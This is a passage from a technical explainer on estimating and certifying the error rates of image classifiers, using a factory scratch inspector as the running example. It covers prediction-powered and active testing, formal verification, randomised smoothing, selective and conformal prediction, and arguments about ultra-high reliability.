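where g is 1 if the second model believes that the classifier is wrong. The first sum covers N images that only the model has checked. The second covers n images that people have checked too, and corrects the model's average mistake.

Suppose the second model marks 0.15% of a million photographs as errors. People check another 10,000 and find 12 errors. The model marks 16 of these photographs, including 10 of the 12 real errors. The estimate is

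0.15% + (12 − 16)/10,000 = 0.11%.

The model and the people disagree on eight photographs, because the model missed two errors and falsely reported six. Almost all the remaining uncertainty in the estimate comes from these eight disagreements, whereas the uncertainty in a plain count would come from the 12 errors. The estimate is therefore as precise as one from about 15,000 human labels. More than 12 disagreements would have made the estimate worse than one without the machine labels, so a model used to check a very accurate classifier must also be very accurate.

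The tester can reduce this risk by multiplying g by a number λ below 1 in both sums. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any λ fixed in advance, even if the model's labels are biased. According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), the best λ saves a share of the labels roughly equal to R², the squared correlation between the model's predictions and the truth. Here R² is 10²/(12 × 16), or 52%.

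Fogliato and colleagues point out that survey statisticians already knew this estimate of an average as the "difference estimator". Combining it with active testing is newer. In *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026), Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues used up to 500 labels to estimate the average loss of classifiers for CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. The combination was generally more accurate than random sampling or active testing alone. Active testing alone did worse than random sampling on both collections, although Kossen and colleagues had found a clear gain from it on CIFAR-100. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues suspect it did worse because their guide predicted the losses poorly.

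### When the guide is wrong

The most dangerous errors are those that the guide fails to predict. Suppose the inspection network confidently labels parts "sound" when a scratch lies beside a drilled hole. A guide based on the network's confidence puts these parts in the easy group, and a second network trained on the same photographs may also do so. If the tester labels only doubtful parts, she will never find these errors.

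If some misclassified images have a tiny chance of selection, the estimate is right on average but usually too low. Suppose the tester draws certain images at a thousandth of their normal rate. She will probably see none of the errors among them, but if she sees one, it counts as 1,000 errors. In a test of 10,000 images, that raises the estimated error rate by ten percentage points. One of the methods in *DeepSample* produced such jumps whenever its sample included a confident mistake, and in three cases its estimates were better with 50 labels than with 800.

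The usual remedy is to draw some of the images at their normal rate. If half the images are drawn this way, no weight can exceed 2, and even a useless guide at most doubles the number of labels needed. DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, calls this a "defensive mixture" in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* and uses it in simulations of cars and drones. It derives an upper bound on the failure probability from the weighted results. The bound holds only if the simulator is realistic and the assumed operating conditions are right.

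Confidence intervals based on the bell curve fail here for the same reason they fail in a plain test with few or no errors. With Neyman allocation in the first example, the tester labels 6,574 easy images and expects about 1.3 errors among them. She will see none in 27% of such tests. As a result, an upper bound that should be too low in 5% of tests is too low in about 14%.

Machine labels can hide the same problem. If the second model's labels match the human labels on every image that has both, the correction and its estimated uncertainty are both zero, even if the model misses some of the classifier's errors. In simulations, *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* found that its formulas became noticeably inaccurate below 20 labels. But when errors are rare, even 10,000 labels can be too few, because the accuracy of the approximation depends on the number of errors and disagreements.

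### Which methods give a valid bound

The table separates methods whose bound holds for any number of labels from those that only improve the estimate.

| Method | What it gives |
|---|---|
| Random sample with the exact binomial bound | Valid bound |
| Stratified sample with an exact bound for each group | Valid bound |
| Importance sampling with a known largest weight and a betting test | Valid bound |
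| Neyman allocation, active testing or prediction-powered inference with a bell-curve interval | Better estimate; the interval becomes reliable only with enough errors |
| Cross-entropy sampling | Better estimate; nobody knows each image's chance of selection |
| Deep Importance Sampling | Better estimate; Arief and colleagues call its guarantee "much weaker" than that of an older method whose bound was 14 times too high |

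Careful sampling can lose its advantage when the tester needs a valid upper bound on the error rate. Suppose the tester with 6,574 easy and 3,426 hard images finds one error among the easy images and 69 among the hard ones. She estimates an error rate of 0.115%. For a bound at 95% confidence, she can allow a 2.5% risk in each group that the bound is too low, which gives bounds of 0.085% for easy images and 2.54% for hard ones. Their weighted total is 0.21%. A simple random sample of 10,000 images with 12 errors gives a slightly tighter bound of 0.19%.

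The betting tests described earlier also work with weighted results. The tester divides each weighted result by the largest possible weight, so that it lies between 0 and 1, and multiplies the final bound by that weight. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) notes that with simpler bounds, a large maximum weight can make guided sampling slower than random sampling, and uses betting to reduce this slowdown.

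*CELEUS* (2026), a method for testing language models, combines guided selection, machine predictions and a betting test. It gives every remaining example a minimum chance of selection, and its bound stays valid no matter when the tester stops. It needed 54% to 62% fewer evaluated examples than other methods to reach the desired precision. But its bound for future cases includes a margin of √(ln(2/α₂)/(2N)), where N is the size of the pool and α₂ is part of the allowed risk. If the factory used a pool of a million parts and set α₂ to 2.5%, this margin alone would be 0.15 percentage points, which is more than the limit on false alarms.

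No guide can shorten a test in which the classifier makes no errors, unless the tester assumes that the guide is right. The images that the guide is least likely to select, up to a share p0 of all images in use, receive at most a share p0 of the draws. If all the errors are among these images, a guided test of n images misses every error with probability at least (1 − p0)^n, the same bound as for a random test.

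For example, the factory might treat 20,000 parts a year as doubtful because their scores are just below the rejection threshold. Suppose the tester inspects all of them and finds no missed scratch. There could still be ten or more misses among the other 980,000 parts. To rule that out at 95% confidence, she would have to inspect about 294,000 of those parts at random without finding a miss, compared with 300,000 in the plain test.

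A proof about the easy cases would remove this obstacle. In *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026), Ray and Thakkar combine sampling with symbolic analysis, in which software proves how a program behaves for a whole range of inputs. In one example, a safety monitor receives a number below 50 in 99.43% of cases. The software proves that the monitor handles all of these numbers correctly, so only the remaining 0.57% of cases need testing, and each test there is 176 times as informative as an ordinary one. The error bound is valid no matter when the process stops. On some programs with rare failures, the method needed up to 100 times fewer runs than random sampling. But the tool handles only small programs that work with whole numbers, and nobody could write down what the software should prove about the scratch inspector.

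A guide can still save the factory a lot of work if the inspector is unfit. Suppose the factory checks the 20,000 doubtful parts and finds 25 missed scratches. An inspector that met the limit of ten a year on average would miss 25 or more in less than one year in 10,000, so the factory can reject this inspector without examining the other parts. The engineers also have 25 photographs to study.

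## Guarantees for single images and for classifiers that may decline

Software can try to prove that no small change to a given photograph alters the classifier's answer. This is possible because an unchanged label is easy to define, even though nobody can define in pixel values what a scratch looks like. Another kind of guarantee applies to classifiers that may decline to answer, and limits how often they are wrong when they do answer.

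### Proving that a label cannot change

*Formal verification* of a network means proving a statement about every image in a defined set. The set usually contains every image whose pixel values all stay within a small distance of the original's. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture can change by up to 2 in either direction on a scale of 0 to 255, the set contains about 10^2147 pictures. The software can't test them one at a time, so it calculates with ranges of values instead.

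The two-unit network that missed scratches of about 3 mm shows how this works. For any length between 3.5 and 4.5 mm, the first unit's output is between 0.5 and 1.5 and the second unit's is 0. The score for "scratched" is then at least 0.5, which is above the score of 0.2 for "sound". This proves that the network answers "scratched" for every length in the range.

For lengths between 2.5 and 3.5 mm, each unit's output is between 0 and 0.5, so the software can conclude only that their sum is between 0 and 1. The true maximum is 0.5, because the two units never reach their largest outputs at the same length. In a deep network, such overestimates grow from layer to layer until the ranges are too wide to prove anything. The software then splits the set and tries again on each piece. Splitting at 3 mm lowers the computed maximum to 0.5, and further splits find the real gap around 3 mm. A large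 network has thousands of places to split, and the work can grow exponentially.

### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, compare 13 verification programs on the same problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved all 18 problems about VGG-16, an ImageNet network with 138 million weights. Some of these problems allowed only one pixel to change, and others allowed all 150,528 pixel values to change.

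Small networks can also be hard to verify. Two vision transformers, a newer type of network, had only two or three layers and classified about 60% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. When each pixel value could change by at most one step, α,β-CROWN proved that 123 of 200 labels would stay the same. A program called ACT reported proofs for all 200. But the designers of this problem set had removed most pictures with known counterexamples, so the set would rarely reveal a false proof, and ACT gave ten wrong answers on other problems.

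Another set of problems came from networks whose developers had trained them to make proofs easier. The table shows four of the six.

| Pictures | Largest change per value | Correct on the originals | Correct and proven stable | Unsettled after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 steps | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, wider network | 2 steps | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 steps | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
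| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 1 step | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Across all six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 checks timed out after using a total of almost 35 days of computing. The training also lowers accuracy. Ordinary networks do far better than 57% on CIFAR-10.

An accurate network can still be hard to verify. Of three networks that classify traffic signs, two were right on more than 95% of German signs. No program could prove any of the 45 statements about them, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36.

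The competition also included camera movements, which matter more to a factory than arbitrary pixel changes. The movements were tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or backwards. The best programs proved 93 of 100 labels stable and found counterexamples for six. These counterexamples may not be real views, because the problem allows each pixel to vary separately within its range, even in combinations that no camera position would produce.

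Verifiers themselves contain mistakes. Eight of the 13 gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, including α,β-CROWN, which did so once. Vibecheck, which was written largely by AI, came second with no recorded mistakes. Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, while the computer running the network rounds its numbers. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

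### A majority vote among noisy copies

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoid looking inside the network, so their method works for a network of any size. *Randomised smoothing* turns the network into a new classifier that decides by majority vote:

1. Make 100 copies of the image, add random noise to every pixel value of each copy, and note the label that the network gives most often.
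2. Make 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many get this label.
3. Calculate a lower confidence bound p on the probability of this label, using the same exact method as for error rates.
4. If p is above one half, return the label with a certified radius. Otherwise, decline to answer.

The *certified radius* is the size of change to the image within which the majority label provably stays the same. To measure a change, one puts pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, squares the change in each value, adds up the squares and takes the square root. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the radius is

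R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p.

Changing the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. The formula comes from the worst case, in which all the copies with a different label lie on the side towards which the cloud moves. A change of size d could then reduce the majority label's share from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which equals one half when d = R. Cohen and colleagues proved that certifying a larger radius requires knowing more about the network than these probabilities.

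Suppose the noise level is 0.5, all 100,000 copies get the same label, and the allowed risk of a false certificate is α = 0.001. The lower bound is

p = 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993,

and Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is about 3.81, so the radius is 0.5 × 3.81 ≈ 1.9. Even a few dissenting copies reduce it noticeably.

| Copies with the same label | Lower bound on the probability | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 99.993% | 1.9 |
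| 99,900 | 99.87% | 1.5 |
| 99,000 | 98.9% | 1.1 |
| 60,000 | 59.5% | 0.1 |

Using a million copies instead, all with the same label, would raise the radius only from 1.9 to 2.2.

The certificate applies to the majority vote, not to the original network, so the factory would have to use the vote in production. In 2019, certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds, and at that speed a million parts would take three and a half years. A vote without a certificate needs far fewer copies. With 100 copies, each vote took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier declined to answer for 12% of the pictures. With 10,000 copies, it declined for 1%.

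### Certified accuracy in 2019 and now

*Certified accuracy* at a given radius is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly with at least that certified radius. Cohen and colleagues reached these values on ImageNet, using a ResNet-50 as the underlying network:

| Radius | Accuracy of the majority vote on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
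| 2.0 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% |

An ordinary ResNet-50 gets about 76%, so the guarantee lowers accuracy even on unaltered images. More noise allows a larger radius but hides more of the image.

Later methods first remove the noise with an image generator and then classify the cleaned copies, which improved the results but could take up to 52 minutes per image. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, trained a single network to do both jobs in one step. Its certified accuracy on ImageNet, averaged over the radii they tested, was 5.3 percentage points higher than that of the methods that use a generator, and it needed about an eighty-fifth of the computation.

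On CIFAR-10, *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a certified accuracy of 86.1% at radius 0.5, against 69.8% for the best earlier method in its comparison. It measures the size of a change to an image by adding up the absolute changes in pixel values, so these figures can't be compared with those in the table. It replaces much of the sampling with a calculation on a locally linear approximation of the network, so an engineer who relies on its certificates should check how closely the approximation matches the real network.

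Smoothing always leaves a small risk of a false certificate. At α = 0.001, up to 1,000 in a million certificates could be false on average. *Lipschitz-bounded* networks remove this risk because their design limits how much a change to the image can change the scores. If the highest score is far enough ahead, no small change to the image can put another score above it. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) presents these networks as an alternative to smoothing, whose guarantee is only probabilistic.

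Until recently, such networks were small and did badly on ImageNet. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled them up to two billion weights. One version is right on 57.0% of ImageNet pictures and has a certified accuracy of 41.2% at radius 0.14. Another version, trained for larger changes, has a certified accuracy of 22.4% at radius 1, well below the 37% that smoothing reached in 2019. On CIFAR-10, the best LipNeXt network is right on 92.7% of pictures and has a certified accuracy of 81.7% at radius 0.14.

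### A certificate can protect a wrong label

Researchers can report certified accuracy because they know the true labels of their test images, but a worker on the packing line doesn't know the true label of each part. If all 100,000 noisy copies of a scratched part's image get the label "sound", the certificate has the full radius of 1.9 even though the label is wrong. This could well happen with faint scratches, because the noise that hides an attacker's changes can also hide a scratch.

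For scratches, a large radius can even be a bad sign. Suppose the photograph of a sound part measures 224 × 224 pixels and has a certified radius of 1.9. A scratch 10 mm long and one pixel wide covers 100 pixels at the factory's resolution. If it darkens each of their three colour values by 25 steps, the change has size

√(300 × 25²) / 255 ≈ 1.7.

This change is inside the radius, so the classifier would provably label the part "sound" even with the scratch. The factory should therefore work out how large a change its smallest relevant scratch makes before asking for a certified radius.

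Many harmless changes lie outside the radius. A change of size 1.9 spread evenly over a 224 × 224 photograph alters each value by about 1.25 steps. If a new lamp raises every value by 5 steps, the change has size 7.6, four times the radius. Fog, a new camera angle or a different object usually changes the picture even more. The classifier may still be right in these cases, but the certificate doesn't cover them. A photograph of the next part on the line is also a new image and needs its own certificate.

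### Allowing a small share of harmful changes

Training a classifier to keep the same label after every possible change can greatly reduce its accuracy. *Probabilistic robustness* allows the label to differ for up to a share κ of changes drawn at random from a stated distribution. Zhang and Sun note that researchers have used κ from 1% to 50%, and cite an accuracy loss of about 5% for κ = 10%, compared with 35% for training that aims at a full guarantee.

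This requirement is easy to test, because the tester can choose realistic changes and doesn't need new labels. She could take one photograph of a scratched part and vary its position, brightness and sharpness at random, within limits that leave the scratch visible. If the label stays the same in 299 random versions, she can conclude from the zero-error formula, with 95% confidence, that at most 1% of such changes alter it. This bound doesn't apply to an attacker, who would deliberately look for changes that alter the label.

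Even a κ of 1% would be too high for the scratch inspector. If every scratched part passed this test but the inspector missed the scratch in 1% of each part's possible photographs, it would miss 1% of all scratches, five times the limit. Zhang and Sun proved that letting a classifier vote over the altered versions of an image improves its accuracy under this requirement. Voting helps less when the scratch is hard to see in every version.

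### Choosing when to decline

Smoothing declines when the vote is too close. *Selective classification* applies the same idea to any classifier that produces a confidence score. The classifier answers if its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise passes the image to a person. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, describe the result with two numbers:

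coverage = images with an answer / all images,

selective risk = wrong answers / images with an answer.

Raising the threshold usually lowers the selective risk, but it also lowers coverage. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) distinguishes two ways to choose the threshold. A user can fix the highest acceptable risk and look for the largest coverage, or fix the lowest acceptable coverage and look for the smallest risk. The second suits a factory with a fixed number of inspectors, who can check only a limited number of declined images.

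To guarantee a limit on the risk, the tester needs labelled *calibration* images that were not used in training. For each possible threshold, she counts the accepted images and the errors among them, and calculates the exact upper bound on the risk. She then picks the threshold that accepts the most images while keeping this bound below the target. Because she chooses after seeing the results, she must correct for all the thresholds she tried, as when the factory approves groups separately.

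### What the caution costs

*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) tried this with a network that classified 92.92% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. It compared five scores for predicting errors, each with 21 thresholds and calibration sets of 250, 500 and 1,000 images, for a total of 315 rules. The bounds for all 315 rules hold at once with 95% confidence.

The target was a selective risk of at most 5%. With 1,000 calibration images, the best rule accepted 8,482 of the 10,000 test images and misclassified 174 of them. The observed error rate was 2.05%, less than half the target. The difference comes from the calibration stage, where the rule made 15 errors on the 846 images it accepted, a rate of 1.8%.

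| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Measured error rate | 1.8% |
| Upper bound if the tester had fixed this one rule beforehand | about 2.7% |
| Upper bound with a correction for the 21 thresholds of one score | about 3.5% |
| Upper bound with a correction for all 315 rules | 4.0% |
| Target | 5% |

The gap between 4.0% and 5% remains because each step to the next threshold adds about 5% of the images, and the next step would have accepted enough doubtful images to push the bound above the target. A user who wants one working classifier doesn't need to compare five scores and three calibration sizes, so they could use a shorter list of rules, which would make the bound less conservative.

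The rule declined 1,518 pictures (15.2%). The network had labelled 984 of these correctly, or about two thirds. Coverage was lower with fewer calibration images, at 80.6% with 500 and 70.8% with 250.

A loss of this size would be unworkable in the factory. Its staff have time for about 1,000 false alarms and declined sound parts a year, but declining 15% of all parts would send them 150,000 parts a year.

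The factory would also have to limit the share of scratched parts that the inspector accepts as "sound", because a classifier that calls every part "sound" would meet a 5% target without ever declining. To prove a limit of 0.2%, the factory would still have to test the inspector on 1,497 scratched parts and find that it accepts none of them. Being able to decline makes the inspector more likely to pass this test but doesn't reduce the number of parts needed.

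### Returning a set of labels

*Conformal prediction* also uses calibration images, but it returns a set of labels instead of declining. Suppose the tester has 999 labelled images and wants the set to contain the right label 95% of the time. For each image, she subtracts the true label's score from 1, so a high result means a bad prediction. Her cutoff is the 950th smallest result. For a new image, she subtracts each label's score from 1 and includes every label whose result is at or below the cutoff. The set may contain only "cat" for a clear picture, but both "cat" and "dog" for a doubtful one.

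If the new image and the calibration images come from the same random process, the set contains the right label at least 95% of the time. This holds for any network, although a poor one will produce large sets. The guarantee applies to all sets together, so sets with only one label may be right less than 95% of the time. A worker relying on such a label would want to know how often it is right. Selective classification directly bounds the error rate among accepted answers.

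The ordinary version fails for rare scratches, because a classifier that always returned "sound" would satisfy it. The factory could instead calibrate on scratched parts alone and require that at least 99.8% of the sets for those parts include "scratched". It would then need only 499 scratched parts, a third as many as in the zero-error test.

Only 499 parts are needed because the guarantee is weaker. The 0.2% is an average over all the calibration samples the factory might have drawn. Some samples give a better cutoff than others, and with 499 parts the true miss rate would exceed 0.2% for up to 37% of samples. The test with 1,497 parts keeps that risk at 5%. A supplier who quotes a conformal guarantee should therefore say whether it holds on average or with a stated confidence for the classifier delivered.

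Researchers also combine conformal prediction with certificates for small changes, so that the prediction set keeps its guarantee even if somebody has slightly altered the image. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) looks for more efficient ways to do this.

### Errors made with high confidence

How much a classifier gains by declining depends on how well its confidence predicts its errors. Confidence predicted errors fairly well in Gogulapati's experiment, where a randomly chosen wrong answer had lower confidence than a randomly chosen right one about 92% of the time. He also measured how far each picture's features lay from the average for its predicted class. This distance alone ranked such pairs correctly 82% of the time, and adding it to two confidence scores lowered the share they ranked correctly from 92% to 88%.

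But the network was overconfident. On 1,000 images set aside from training, its average confidence was 98.1%, while its accuracy was 92.4%. It made eight errors on the 5,000 test images on which it was most confident, a rate of 0.16%, with an upper bound of about 0.29% at 95% confidence. So even declining half of all images would not have proved an error rate below 0.2%.

Like an overall error rate, a selective risk can hide poor performance on one group of images. If the inspection classifier confidently labels parts with scratches beside drilled holes as "sound", no reasonable threshold will send those parts to a person, and their conformal sets will contain only "sound".

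The guarantees for selective classification and conformal prediction also assume that future images resemble the calibration images. If the factory changes its lamps, the classifier may make more errors without becoming less confident. Gogulapati ran no tests with altered images and warns that the name ShiftGuard is not evidence that the method detects such changes. After changing its lamps, the factory would have to draw and label new calibration images.

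A second, closer photograph can catch some confident errors. Ding and Zhang's small model answers again after zooming in. Whenever its first answer was wrong with at least 98% confidence and it selected a region to enlarge, its second answer was either different or less than 98% confident. The factory could similarly photograph doubtful areas at higher magnification. This would help with scratches that are too small in the first photograph, but if the classifier has never learned to recognise a kind of scratch, it may miss it at any magnification.

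## Error rates too small to test before release

The scratch inspector may miss at most one scratch in 500, and the factory can test that with 1,497 scratched parts. Other limits are far lower. Wiesbrock's railway may overlook at most one person in 100 million, a rate 200,000 times smaller, and critical aircraft equipment must commonly have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In 1993, two papers argued that no feasible test before release can show that complex software meets such limits.

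### The argument from 1993

A limit of 10^-9 failures per hour isn't absurdly strict. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years. But to show with 95% confidence that a system meets the limit, a tester would need to run it for about 3 × 10^9 hours, or some 340,000 years, without a failure.

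Testing many copies at once doesn't shorten the test enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a flight computer that fails with probability 10^-9 on a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies, the average wait for the first failure would still be 114 years, and the computers are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

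Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion by asking what a clean record predicts. If a program has run for t hours without a failure and nobody knows anything else about it, the chance that it runs for another s hours without one is

t / (t + s).

If a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, the chance that it will run another 1,000 without failing is therefore one half. To reach the same chance for a billion hours, testers must first watch it run for a billion hours without failing.

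Finding and repairing faults doesn't shorten the wait enough. Butler and Finelli examined a program whose failure probability per input was 98% after the first repair and 0.08% after the sixth. If later repairs continued this trend, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the aircraft limit, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini add that a repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit on the harm it could do.

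### Three hundred million labelled images

For an image classifier with a tolerated error rate of 10^-8, the zero-error test requires about 300 million images. Computers can classify that many quickly. A camera that takes ten images a second could record them in less than a year, but successive frames are nearly identical, so the recording would count as far fewer independent images.

Labelling is a bigger obstacle. At five seconds per image, labelling 300 million images would take about 260 people a full working year. If they mislabelled one image in 10,000, an expert would have to settle about 30,000 disagreements between their labels and the classifier's. Errors shared by the people and the classifier would remain hidden, and bounding the rate of those errors at 10^-8 would take another 300 million checks by a more reliable method.

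Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, write that faster computers have made much longer tests possible, but that doubts about the test equipment and the recorded right answers then limit what a tester can claim. They also write that the limit on what anyone can prove depends on the system and the evidence people can collect about it, and they reject the common reading that they had set a fixed limit, such as 10^-4. It may be feasible to demonstrate a rate of 10^-5, which takes 300,000 images, for a classifier whose labels are easy to check.

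### Starting from a prior belief

Before the test, a *Bayesian* assessor states how likely she thinks various error rates are. These probabilities are her *prior*, and she updates them with the test result. Her final 95% is a degree of belief about this one classifier, not a statement about the test procedure.

It is hard to justify a complete prior, with a probability for every possible error rate. *Conservative Bayesian inference* asks only for a partial one, such as "I am 90% sure that the error rate is at most ε". It then looks for the least favourable prior that fits this statement. If the test produces no errors, that prior puts the favourable 90% exactly at ε and the other 10% just above the tolerated rate p0, where a bad classifier has the best chance of getting through. With θ for the initial belief, the belief after n images without an error is at least

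θ(1 − ε)^n / (θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p0)^n).

To reach 95%, the assessor needs about

n = ln(19 × (1 − θ)/θ) / (p0 − ε).

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied this method to self-driving cars. American drivers caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show that a car is at least as safe using the ordinary method, a company must drive it 275 million miles without a death. The table shows what happens if the company starts with some confidence that its car is 100 times safer than those drivers. The figures for 10% and 90% in the second column are from Zhao and colleagues, and the others follow from the formula. The last column applies the formula to a classifier with an error rate limit of 10^-8 and a hoped-for rate of 10^-10.

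| Belief before the test | Miles without a death | Images without an error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million | 519 million |
| 50% | 273 million | 297 million |
| 90% | 69 million | 75 million |
| 95% | 0 | 0 |

The assessor in the last row is already 95% sure and doesn't need a test, so the method is only as good as the reasons for the initial belief. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these reasons could come from a simple safety system that engineers can verify by conventional means, such as one that stops the car, but a trained classifier has no part that simple.

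A development method's good track record is another possible reason to believe that a new classifier reaches an error rate of 10^-8. If the method has reached that rate in all n previous attempts, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it will do so again at (n + 1)/(n + 2), or about 92% after ten successes. But nobody could have confirmed those ten successes without testing each classifier on 300 million images.

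Once failures occur, a strong prior belief in the car's safety increases the mileage needed. With 43 deaths on record, the company that started out 90% confident that its car was 100 times safer than human drivers would need 78.9 billion miles to support a death rate slightly below theirs. An assessor who considered all rates equally likely beforehand would need 6.4 billion. The company needs more miles because the deaths contradict its initial belief, and it takes a very long safe record to outweigh them.

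The kind of error also affects how confident an assessor can be. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider an assessor who is 90% sure that a classifier meets its goal and then learns of one error. If the log records only "error", enough further successes can restore her confidence. If it records "miss", her worst-case confidence drops to zero and stays there. This is because her initial claim allows for the possibility that a classifier meeting the goal makes only false alarms, in which case a single miss proves that this one doesn't meet it. She can avoid this by also stating the lowest plausible rate for each kind of error. Leaving the kind of error out of the log would also give a more favourable result, but only because the assessment would then ignore relevant evidence.

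### Two classifiers instead of one

If two classifiers each fail on one image in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both fail on one in a million. Testing each at 10^-3 takes only about 3,000 images. In general, if both have error rate p and their errors have correlation r, the probability that both are wrong is

p² + r × p(1 − p).

With p = 10^-3 and a correlation of 0.2, the probability that both classifiers fail together is about 2 × 10^-4. This is only five times lower than the error rate of a single classifier, and 200 times what it would be if the failures were independent. To keep the joint rate below 2 × 10^-6, the correlation would have to be at most about 0.001.

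Classifiers can have correlated errors even if their developers never share data or ideas. Suppose 1% of images are hard, and two classifiers each get a random tenth of those wrong and everything else right. Each has an error rate of 10^-3, but both are wrong on 1% × 10% × 10% = 10^-4 of all images, a hundred times the 10^-6 expected if their errors were independent. Littlewood and Strigini give this as one reason why separately written programs fail on the same inputs. If one program fails on an input, that input is probably difficult, so the other is more likely to fail on it too.

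An experiment with conventional software by Knight and Leveson, described by Butler and Finelli, supports this. They ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, and they failed together so often that Knight and Leveson could reject the hypothesis of independent failures at the 99% level. Image classifiers may fail together even more often, since developers often train them on the same public photographs. The copies of ResNet-50 that shared most of their errors were trained this way.

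A short test also can't show that errors are independent. In an example from Butler and Finelli, two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, so if their failures were independent, they would fail together once in 10 billion hours. Even if they failed together a thousand times as often, once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would probably not show a joint failure. To prove a joint error rate of 10^-8 directly, the tester again needs 300 million images. Comparing the two classifiers' answers doesn't help, because a shared error usually looks like agreement.

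A second safeguard is more convincing if it works on a different principle. Glare doesn't affect a scanner that measures surface height, though both the scanner and the camera could miss a very shallow scratch. Littlewood and Strigini also recommend designing the surrounding system so that the software doesn't need such a low failure rate. At the time, British guidelines for nuclear power stations prohibited assuming a failure probability below 10^-4 for safety-critical software, so the rest of the protection had to come from separate mechanisms.

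### Adding up small regions

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, try to get more out of each labelled image by testing its surroundings as well. Their *reliability assessment model* has four steps:

1. Divide all possible inputs into cells so small that every input in a cell should have the same correct label.
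2. Estimate from collected data how often an input in use falls into each cell.
3. Draw random inputs within each cell and measure how often the network gives the wrong label.
4. Multiply each cell's error rate by its share in use, and add up the results.

The simplest example classifies points in a square, divided into 62,500 cells, instead of images. The estimated error rate was 0.489%, with an upper bound of 0.490% at 97.5% confidence. But the network got 1.8% of the ordinary test points wrong, almost four times the upper bound. A calculation error may explain part of the gap, since the published formula and variance give a bound of about 0.9%, though that is still only half the measured rate.

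The third step is a more likely cause. Many cells contain no labelled point, and for these the method treats the network's most frequent label as correct, so a network that is wrong throughout such a cell is scored as perfect there. Dong and colleagues state this assumption and six others, including that the collected data reflect actual use, that inputs are spread evenly within each cell, and that the estimates for different cells are independent.

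The space of possible photographs has far too many cells to examine one by one. For handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, Dong and colleagues compressed each image into 8 or 16 numbers, used these to estimate how common the image was, and tested the surroundings of randomly selected images. For the scratch inspector, even the first step is doubtful, because a faint scratch changes so few pixels that a scratched part and a sound one can fall into the same cell. The method can show which common kinds of image have unstable labels, and the researchers suggest using its results as prior knowledge in a Bayesian argument. But a prior that relies partly on the network's own answers is a weak basis for claiming an error rate of 10^-8.

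### Simulated images

A simulator supplies the correct label with every image it produces. A computer that renders and classifies 100 images a second would process 300 million in 35 days. Testers must still show that the classifier fails as often on simulated images as on real ones.

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, propose a way to check a simulator. The tester measures the failure rate in a limited number of real situations and in comparable simulated ones. The simulator passes if the two estimates differ by less than a chosen tolerance with a chosen confidence. In their invented example, the failures are a car's near misses, the tolerance is two percentage points and the confidence is 95%.

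| Test | Near misses | Rate | Confidence that the difference is within tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 real situations | 17 | 3.4% | – |
| 2,000 simulated | 45 | 2.25% | 83% |
| 4,000 simulated | 102 | 2.55% | 91% |
| 2,000 simulated, improved simulator | 58 | 2.9% | just over 95% |

The improved simulator passes. A run of 50,000 further situations then gives a rate of 2.83%, with an interval from 2.69% to 2.98%. This narrow interval applies only to the simulator. If the real rate on the road can differ by two points, it could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 5%, and more simulations would not narrow this range.

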